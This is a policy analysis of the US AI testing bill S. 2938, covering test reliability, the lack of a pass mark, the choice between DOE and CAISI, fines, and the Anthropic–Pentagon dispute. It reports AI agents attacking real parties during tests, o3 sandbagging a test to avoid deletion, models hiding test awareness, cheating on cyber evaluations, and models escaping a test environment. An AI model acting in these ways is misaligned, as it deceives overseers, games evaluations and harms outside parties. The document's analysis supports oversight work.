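The number 122 comes from a real cyber test described in AISI's *Incident Report*. In July 2026, the institute ran seven models 122 times on its ranges. In 10 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

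Any agency that runs such tests could have the same problem. AISI noticed the activity through general security monitoring and only afterward began introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. S. 2938 requires DOE to recommend containment protocols for developers but sets none for DOE's own tests.

Testers can look for **scheming** by giving a model a reason to deceive and watching what it does. As O'Brien recounts, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score. A test like this can prove that a model schemes in some circumstances, but it can't rule out scheming, because a model that schemes well enough would hide it.

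Tests before release mostly can't measure the **erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets**. DOE could measure how much of a paralegal's work the model can do, or how well it picks out a face in a crowd. But whether paralegals lose their jobs depends on prices, employers and courts, and takes years to become clear. The wording is also a problem because it joins the three items with "and", so on a literal reading an incident has to erode all of them at once.

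Evidence of these harms would have to be collected after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford has urged lawmakers to combine testing with adverse-event reporting, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. S. 2938 has no reporting system, so DOE would have to estimate the likelihood of incidents without a regular count of actual incidents.

### Models that recognize a test

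A test of behavior is informative only if the model behaves the same way afterward. Many models can now tell when someone is testing them. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models in tests and 333 of models in real use, then asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families.

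Those models were answering a direct question, so their answers don't show whether a model thinks about testing unprompted and acts on the thought. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, offers some evidence. On hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, models seemed to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-turn episodes and 6 percent of longer ones in which the model kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the study found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. If suspicion did cause the difference, tests make this model look considerably safer than it is. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and still carried out the hazardous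 instruction.

Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a weaker check. O'Brien reports AISI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 72 and 11 percent for its predecessor. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

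The bill's access to weights would help DOE study whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple statistical probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of all six models it examined. Li and colleagues review work in which other researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness and saw safety-relevant behavior change. DOE could do the same with a model whose weights it held, but a tester who can only send questions could not.

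Cheating distorts results in the other direction by making a model look more capable than it is. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked tried to cheat on cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When the institute asked the models afterward, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Its staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, which slows the work.

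### No pass mark

Suppose DOE's testers conclude in their formal report that the laboratory's model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the laboratory has supplied what DOE requested and submitted to the tests, it can read the report and release the model the next morning without violating S. 2938.

The Act makes deployment depend on participating in the testing program and providing materials, not on the test results. Section 4(b) bans deployment "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", and subsection (a) contains only those two duties. Section 5, which sets out the program, gives the Secretary of Energy no power to accept or reject a model, and no provision makes the Department of Energy's recommended precautions binding.

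Several press accounts mistakenly described an approval requirement. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said developers would submit information "for testing and approval before deployment". Nextgov referred to required safety criteria and said fines would run for each day a tool operated "without government clearance". PYMNTS reported that developers could not deploy until they met criteria the program would set. Biometric Update correctly described deployment as conditional on compliance, but later in the same article referred to "pre-market approvals". The mistake is understandable, because a rule that systems must be tested before release can sound like a rule that they must pass. It also makes the bill look much stricter than it is, both to people who want dangerous models kept off the market and to people who fear a federal licensing office.

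### What "participate" means

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". DOE would have no formal veto, but it might have one in practice because the bill never defines "participate" and sets no deadline for DOE to finish a test.

Suppose the laboratory delivers its weights on 1 March and plans to launch on 1 May, but DOE is still testing in June. If participating means submitting the model and cooperating, the laboratory complied in March and could launch on schedule. If it means completing the tests, the laboratory can't launch until DOE is done, and DOE can take as long as it likes. The more lenient reading fits the text better, because the penalty falls on a person who violates a duty and a developer can't control how fast DOE works. But because the minimum fine is $1 million a day, a cautious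 general counsel would probably want DOE's written agreement before the launch.

Even on the lenient reading, DOE could delay a release with a late request. If it asked for all 160 terabytes of training data on 30 April, the laboratory would arguably be out of compliance until it delivered the data. The laboratory could object that the data were not "necessary to carry out the program", but it might be wrong.

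The missing definition also matters between enactment and the program's opening, when the duty would already seem to apply. A court might decide that no one can participate in a program that doesn't exist, and that the duty therefore doesn't apply until DOE opens the program. Or it might apply the ban as written, in which case no one could lawfully release a covered model for up to three months.

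The bill has no grace period for models already on the market. A company selling access to a covered chatbot before enactment would presumably have to withdraw it or risk a fine until it could join the testing program. Once the program opened, all such models would need testing at about the same time, which would strain DOE's capacity.

Congress could fix most of this in a few lines. It could delay the duty until the program opens, let existing models stay available while awaiting testing, and treat a developer as having participated if DOE hasn't finished within a set period, such as 60 days. As introduced, the bill leaves all of this to DOE's discretion or to a court.

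### Evidence first, rules later

The bill's supporters think Congress should learn what advanced models do before regulating them. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie stresses that DOE would generate empirical data to guide later oversight. MIRI says the bill "creates understanding today so that we can take action tomorrow" and would also give the government technical skill it will need whatever rules come later.

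The current state of testing partly supports this argument. If Congress had banned every model with a known jailbreak, none of the systems that AISI tested could have gone on sale. Requiring a pass mark on tests for scheming would be worse, because it would favor the models best at recognizing the test.

As written, the bill lets a developer release a model that DOE knows to be dangerous. The formal report might still do some good. A company that ignored a written federal warning would struggle to plead ignorance in a later lawsuit, and officials might act under other federal powers. But the report goes to the developer, and no provision requires DOE to alert Congress to urgent findings, so DOE could wait for its next yearly plan. Open-weight models have recently taken six to seven months to match the best closed models' cybersecurity scores, so a hacking ability that DOE found in its first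 round of tests might appear in a free, downloadable model before Congress had read about it.

The sponsors' case for urgency makes the delay harder to defend. In a September 2026 letter reported by Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public systems, and warned that Congress could not put off legislation much longer. Yet their bill would postpone any safety standard for at least a year, and it might not have prevented such an incident. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), OpenAI models escaped their testing environment in July 2026 and compromised another organization's network. This happened during an internal evaluation, which a ban on deployment doesn't cover.

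The bill would openly regulate companies by forcing them to hand over their weights or pay $1 million a day, though critics on the other side call it regulation in disguise. Chemical Facility Security News also makes the weak point that no language in the bill would prohibit DOE from regulating developers. An agency needs authority from Congress to impose binding rules, and the lack of a prohibition doesn't grant it.

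The instructions for the plan are stronger evidence for the charge. They say DOE "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. Read literally, this doesn't allow DOE to conclude from the tests that licensing is unnecessary. Congress would be deciding part of the answer before any evidence is collected, even though the bill's stated purpose is to base regulation on evidence. Congress could still ignore the recommendation, and a Secretary who opposed licensing could recommend a very light version.

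Reason mainly objects that the time and resources companies spend on making their tools safe could otherwise go toward keeping America's lead in AI. Developers of the largest models already pay for a good deal of testing, so the extra burden depends mostly on how long DOE makes them wait, which the bill doesn't specify.

S. 2938 treats biological weapons, hacking and scheming alike, but the case for waiting to set a standard is weakest where the tests are most reliable. Testers can already measure a model's help with biological weapons or hacking well enough to support at least a temporary hold on a model with alarming results, and some rival bills do require approval. Tests for scheming are much less reliable, so the sponsors have a good reason to collect data on it before setting a standard.

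### Superintelligence and nationalization

The program also has to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. The plan for Congress must cover self-replication, autonomous decision-making and the ability to automate AI development, all of which DOE's testers can observe to some extent. But the bill's definition of superintelligence refers to what a system could "potentially" do to its own functions, so DOE would be making a forecast, and people with the same test results could disagree about it completely.

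DOE must then develop options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The bill names only one option, "potential nationalization", alongside unspecified "other strategic measures". Nationalization would give the government ownership of an AI company, or perhaps only of its models and data centers. Under this clause, DOE could only propose nationalization, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

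It's unclear when DOE would have to start writing the options. The condition might describe the emergency they are meant for, in which case DOE should prepare them in advance. Or it might be a trigger, so that DOE could wait until superintelligence seemed likely. The bill doesn't say who would decide that it was likely, or on what evidence. Preparing in advance makes more sense, since a plan to take over a company would be of little use if DOE started writing it when the company was already close to building superintelligence.

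Reason called the clause ominous. MIRI welcomed it as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously, but considered it a large omission that the plan for Congress doesn't have to consider development abroad. If a foreign laboratory were about to build a superintelligent system, nationalizing American companies would not stop it. MIRI wants the plan to explain how the United States could be sure that other countries were also preventing or managing superintelligence, most likely through international agreements with ways to verify compliance.

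## Energy or Commerce as the testing agency

S. 2938 gives all of this work to DOE, although Commerce's CAISI already tests AI models. The testing agency needs staff with security clearances, classified facilities, computers that can run the models, expertise in evaluating AI, funding, and some independence from companies and politicians. DOE is far ahead in handling classified information and in computing power. CAISI has more experience with frontier models but very little funding, and neither is especially independent.

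### Weapons secrets

The case for DOE is strongest on nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make them is "Restricted Data", which is secret from the moment anyone produces it unless the government has declassified it. DOE has the secret questions needed to test a model and people cleared to judge the answers. A company lacks both, so it can't easily check what information about bombs its own model can produce.

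Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether the models would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that let the company see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. To avoid exposing government secrets or users' chats, Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial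 prompts it had generated. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. The test was therefore a weak check on false alarms, and in real use the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. The project still shows that DOE can work with a company on secret material. It is weaker evidence that DOE could run all of S. 2938's program, because it dealt with one danger and one willing company.

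CAISI could hardly have done this alone. NIST says CAISI's job is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of risks such as hacking and chemical weapons, although its agreements with developers also permit classified testing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's duties in May 2026, expects it to develop tests on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons jointly with agencies such as DOE. They could do so through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

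### Computing power

DOE's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an earlier Senate bill. They also have some of the world's largest supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, became the world's top-ranked supercomputer in November 2024, and NNSA uses it for classified simulations of nuclear weapons.

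Testing a model takes far less computation than training one. A 500-billion-parameter model uses about 10^12 operations to generate a token, two for each parameter. A large round of tests that generated 10 billion tokens would therefore take 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of the bill's threshold. A hundred chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would finish in about three days. Generation usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the tests might take a few weeks, but CAISI could rent that many chips. The Institute for Progress budgets only 8 percent as much for CAISI's computing as for its staff and overheads.

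DOE's real advantage is that many of its computers are already secure enough for classified work, so it could put a company's model weights and classified test questions on the same machine. This may not be decisive, since Anthropic drew on its partnership with Amazon's cloud business for the NNSA tests.

### Experience with frontier models

CAISI began in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center's new mandate put more weight on foreign AI, but its main work stayed much the same.

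OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the center in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. The center announced that day that it had done more than 40 evaluations. Its staff test models' skill at hacking, chemistry and biology, check whether outsiders can hijack AI agents, and compare Chinese models with American ones. DOE's best-known testing of frontier models deals only with nuclear risk.

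Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models. It adds that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. That comparison looks bad for CAISI, but some of its findings may be secret.

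All of CAISI's testing of unreleased models depends on the developers' consent. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, find no clear legal power to let the president force a company to submit a model. They suggest that laboratories may still agree to testing two or three weeks before a release, because none wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after bypassing federal testers. But they call this agreement the biggest "if" in their proposal. Their reasoning is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but much less so for one that is racing a competitor and expects a bad result.

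S. 2938 would remove the need for companies' consent, but this is no reason to prefer DOE, because Congress could also pass a statute requiring companies to take part in a program at CAISI.

The 2024 DOE bill, which Congress never passed, would have built up the skills DOE now lacks. It called for at least 500 new AI researchers, at least eight AI centers at the national laboratories, and a program to evaluate risks that included models deceiving their operators or acting on their own against human intentions. It authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly for using AI in science, energy and defense. DOE would have had 180 days to set up its AI program and three years for much of the safety work. S. 2938 gives DOE 90 days to set up its program, authorizes no money, and adds a power to compel companies.

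The 2024 bill also required DOE to consult the Secretary of Commerce, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other officials about AI risks. S. 2938 does not mention CAISI or any duty to consult. DOE could borrow CAISI's tests and staff, the obvious way to start within 90 days. It could also ignore them and put the same five companies through two sets of federal tests.

### Money and staff

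Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Progress puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law with $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" but withdrew an amendment to raise it. The administration has asked for a larger increase, according to budget slides from NIST (2026).

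| CAISI funding | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million |
| Fiscal 2026 with the loan | about $15 million |
| House committee bill, fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" center | $26 million |
| Administration's request, fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" center | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

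The "limited" center could run basic tests for the main dangers, and the "equipped" one could do everything set out for it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The House bill would authorize $20 million, which is less than either center would cost, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Britain's institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reports that this is more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at about 30 people. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000, including overheads, so the $10 million budget would pay for a similar number, 28, and nothing else.

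CAISI isn't growing either. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the center was still inviting AI experts to apply in March 2026. But by 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of them hiring.

The administration says it wants to strengthen CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The budget request would more than double CAISI's funding, but it would also cut NIST as a whole by 55 percent, from about $1.85 billion to about $800 million, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. That cut would make it much harder to fund CAISI with money from the rest of NIST, which is one of the Institute for Progress's ideas.

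The institute's figures also suggest roughly what DOE's program might cost. Its "equipped" center would spend $38.3 million a year on staff to develop and run evaluations and standards. Adding the institute's allowances for overheads, contractors and computing brings the total to about $50 million. That is around a thousandth of DOE's yearly budget. But Congress appropriates most of DOE's money for particular purposes, so the Secretary couldn't simply move it to testing.

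### Conflicts of interest

DOE would be testing companies it also works with. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organizations to support its Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in science, energy and security, Reuters (2025) reported. Microsoft and Google are to supply cloud computing and AI tools. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists all five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI.

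DOE officials would have a reason to soften a finding that a model deceives its operators if a national laboratory had already built a large project around that model. A harsh report could delay DOE's own research and embarrass a partner. A company might also hesitate to dispute a bad result if it hoped for more work with the laboratories. There is no sign that this has happened in NNSA's tests, but S. 2938 has no rule to prevent it, such as a separate chain of command for the testers.

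The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress decided in 1974 that one agency shouldn't do both. Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of the AEC's other work later went to DOE. DOE would have a similar but milder conflict under S. 2938 because it couldn't approve or reject a model.

CAISI has a similar conflict. It is officially the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and NIST's budget slides justify its larger budget partly by the "global adoption of American AI". A report that an American model is dangerous could discourage that adoption. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the center to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because Commerce's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety. Supporters of the current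 arrangement point to NIST's reputation. In an April 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), House members called NIST "a trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards.

That reputation hasn't protected CAISI from the White House. In April 2026, officials forced its director, Collin Burns, to resign after four days in the job because of past work at Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, a former DOE official, left after about three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News). Critics feared the White House would alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money.

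DOE wouldn't be much safer from political pressure. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Energy at any time. Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories, so most of their scientists work for a university or company rather than the government. This gives them some distance from politics, but the Secretary would still control the program and sign the plan for Congress.

### Open or classified testing

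Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat working with Obernolte on a rival bill, wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety "out in the open" rather than have it "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Published results let outside researchers find mistakes in the tests and let businesses avoid unsafe models. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, gave the example of CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which described serious security vulnerabilities in its models.

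But publishing a detailed report on how a model helps with a nerve agent would also show potential attackers which model to use. Testers may need secret intelligence to know what foreign hackers can already do, and companies may share more about their models if they trust the government to keep the information secret. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI therefore set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and the NSA director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd supported a role for the NSA but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and keep publishing where possible.

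Nuclear test results have to stay classified, but how often a model lies to its operators, or how well it does a paralegal's job, mostly doesn't need to be secret. Outside economists would probably judge the effects on jobs better than weapons scientists would. S. 2938 doesn't distinguish between results that need secrecy and results that don't. It would classify even the independent third-party assessments, which is odd because their stated purpose is partly "to maintain transparency".

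Putting the program in a civilian department wouldn't by itself make it transparent. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The ban doesn't seem to have covered everything. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in October Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed in partnership with CAISI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but still hadn't released it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

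Legally requiring the testing agency to publish whatever it safely can would therefore do more for openness than choosing one department over the other. Congress could impose that requirement on DOE as easily as on Commerce.

### How the route limits the choice

Congress can put the testing program in any agency, fund it and require companies to take part. It could also divide the work, with CAISI testing models in general and DOE's laboratories covering nuclear weapons and other classified subjects. That would suit the agencies' strengths better than giving all the testing to one of them.

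A contract condition has to rely on agencies' existing powers and staff. If GSA bought only models that CAISI had tested, GSA could refuse a purchase but would depend for testing on CAISI, which would have no power over the vendor. The vendor would need to reach an agreement with CAISI and wait for the tests, and CAISI would have to tell GSA when they were done. With a staff of about 30, CAISI could easily fall months behind. GSA's contracting officers would then have to delay agencies' purchases or waive the condition, and the agencies would presumably press for waivers.

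GSA could pay for the tests. The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy services from another, and the Institute for Progress suggests using it as a stopgap for CAISI's budget. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it and leave the contract condition without a tester. The House committee's bill would give CAISI that legal basis, though it wouldn't let CAISI compel anyone.

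DOE could also require testing in its own contracts with AI companies. It would then be both buyer and tester, which would make the requirement easier to enforce but the conflict of interest worse.

### A DOE program before the Commerce Committee

S. 2938 would put the program at DOE, but the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Senate normally refers a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, and S. 2938 regulates a technology sold in interstate commerce. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST, and therefore CAISI. The Committee on Energy and Natural Resources oversees most of DOE's civilian work, and the Armed Services Committee oversees NNSA. The 2024 DOE bill had an advantage because its sponsor, Senator Joe Manchin, chaired the energy committee.

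The senators who would first amend S. 2938 are therefore not the ones who know DOE's laboratories best, and they may prefer an agency they already oversee. Moving the program would take little redrafting, because the bill defines "Secretary" once, as the Secretary of Energy, and separately places the program "within the Department of Energy". Changing those two phrases would transfer every duty in the bill to the Commerce Department, most likely to CAISI. The funding would then have to come from the appropriations bill that covers NIST instead of the one that covers DOE.

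## Fines under the bill and remedies under a contract

S. 2938 enforces its requirements through one sentence in section 4(c), which says that anyone who violates the duty to participate or the ban on deployment "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation." The fine applies to unlawful releases as well as failures to submit information, although MeriTalk described it as a charge only for the latter. A federal agency that buys AI has more remedies under its contract, with established procedures, but most of them only deprive the vendor of the government's own business.

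### What the penalty clause leaves out

The clause doesn't specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. "Shall be fined" is the usual wording of criminal statutes, while civil statutes usually make a violator "liable for a civil penalty". But the bill provides no prison term and doesn't refer to the criminal code's sentencing rules. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt. A jury would probably also have to decide how many days it lasted, as the Supreme Court required in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a case about daily fines for storing mercury without a permit. In a civil case, the government would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not.

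The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine and gives DOE no power to do so, which presumably leaves the Justice Department to bring a case in federal court. A company that lost could appeal in the ordinary way, but the bill has no procedure for contesting a DOE request before the fine starts to run. A laboratory that refused to hand over its training data because it believed DOE didn't need them, and lost in court 180 days later, would owe at least $180 million.

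A developer can violate the bill without intending to or being careless. Suppose a developer honestly estimates that a model took 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train, then discovers 200 days after launch that reinforcement learning had pushed the total over the threshold. Its minimum fine would be $200 million, the same as for a company that had deliberately hidden the model. If the fine is criminal, the honest developer might avoid it, because courts usually presume that a crime requires some knowledge of the facts, even when the statute doesn't mention it.

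The fine applies to "a person", which in federal law normally includes individuals as well as companies. Because the bill covers anyone who "codes" an advanced system, a literal reading would include the engineers who wrote the system's code. Prosecutors are unlikely to demand $1 million a day from an employee, but the bill should rule that out.

It's also unclear how courts would count violations. A company that releases a model without participating in the program violates both the duty and the ban. This could be one violation, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day, or two. Participating and supplying materials are arguably separate duties, which could raise the minimum to $3 million a day, and a company with several covered models might owe that much for each. Courts tend to read ambiguous penalties narrowly, so the lowest figure is the most likely.

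Daily fines may be harder to apply to open-weight releases. A company offers a chatbot subscription every day, so each day without compliance is naturally a day of violation. Publishing weights is arguably a single act, finished the day the developer uploads them. The fine for the release itself might then be only $1 million, although the model would stay in circulation permanently. The developer would keep accruing fines for staying out of the program, but it could stop them by joining.

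### What the minimum fine would cost

At $1 million a day, a violation costs at least $90 million over 90 days and $365 million over a year. Refusing to participate for the program's full seven years would cost about $2.6 billion. The one-year minimum equals 1 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and its revenue grew further that spring.

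| Annual revenue | Minimum for 90 days | Minimum for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4.5 times revenue | 18 times revenue |
| $14 billion | 0.6% of revenue | 2.6% of revenue |
| $36.5 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 1% of revenue |

The minimum fine alone might not deter a large laboratory. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day in profit and complying with DOE's requests would delay its release by 60 days. Waiting would cost $300 million in lost profit, while releasing the model unlawfully would cost at least $60 million in fines. At the minimum rate, breaking the law would be more profitable than complying whenever a day's delay cost the company more than $1 million.

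The lack of a maximum fine is probably a better deterrent. If a company treated the fine as a fee, a judge could set it much higher, though a very large fine might face a constitutional challenge. Investors and business customers would also worry about a company that openly broke federal law. But the bill doesn't expressly let DOE ask a court to stop a release, so a company willing to pay the fines might keep its model on the market for some time.

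Companies that train covered models from scratch could usually afford the fine for a short violation. Training on 20,000 chips for 145 days, which is enough to reach the threshold, uses about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, more than the minimum fine for a 90-day violation.

The fines are a much greater threat to a startup that fine-tunes someone else's covered model. At the same price, training a 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of medical records costs about $4,000. The minimum fine for one day is about 240 times that amount, and a month of fines would bankrupt most startups. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to the startup and harder for a large laboratory to ignore.

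### How an agency can penalize a contractor

If GSA bought only CAISI-tested models and a company bid with an untested one, the contracting officer would choose another supplier. The company would owe nothing, because it hadn't broken any law. It could protest the decision to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts, or to the Court of Federal Claims.

If the company already had a contract and stopped submitting its models, the officer could send a cure notice, a letter that identifies the failure and usually gives the company at least ten days to correct it. If the company didn't correct it, the officer could terminate the contract for default and might charge the company any extra cost of buying a replacement. The government can also end a contract for its own convenience, without alleging fault, but it then has to pay for the work done and the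 reasonable costs of stopping.

Suspension and debarment exclude a company from future business with the whole executive branch. A suspension usually lasts while the government investigates, and a debarment generally lasts up to three years. The company gets notice and a chance to respond, and agencies may exclude it only to protect the government, not to punish the company. One missed test would rarely be enough, because the usual grounds are fraud, other serious misconduct or a record of failing to perform contracts.

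The heaviest financial liability comes under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly bills the government on the basis of a false statement owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and the statement has to be material to the government's decision to pay. If a company falsely certified that CAISI had tested a model, sold agencies $100 million of access to it, and a court treated the whole price as the loss, the company would owe $300 million in damages, not far below a year's minimum fine under S. 2938. If the model had worked properly, the court might subtract its value from the loss, which could greatly reduce the damages.

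The False Claims Act also makes violations easier to discover. A private whistleblower can bring the case and generally receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, or $45 million to $90 million in this example. An engineer who knew the company had skipped a test would have a strong reason to report it. S. 2938 offers no such reward, even though DOE could easily miss a company's secret training run.

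### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the government went far beyond these ordinary remedies against Anthropic in a dispute over safety limits the company wanted to keep. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

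That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

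In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without its usage limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

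The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, including activity unrelated to the military. The formal designations followed in early March under two procurement laws. Congress wrote the older one, section 3252 of title 10, to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

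The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that claimed a say in military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call for permission before making an exception to the company's limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company can decline the government's business but can't reasonably become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

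Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It submitted evidence that it couldn't view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then dropped its claim about interference during combat and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before approving it for use. This was pre-deployment testing by a buyer, and it covered only the military's own systems.

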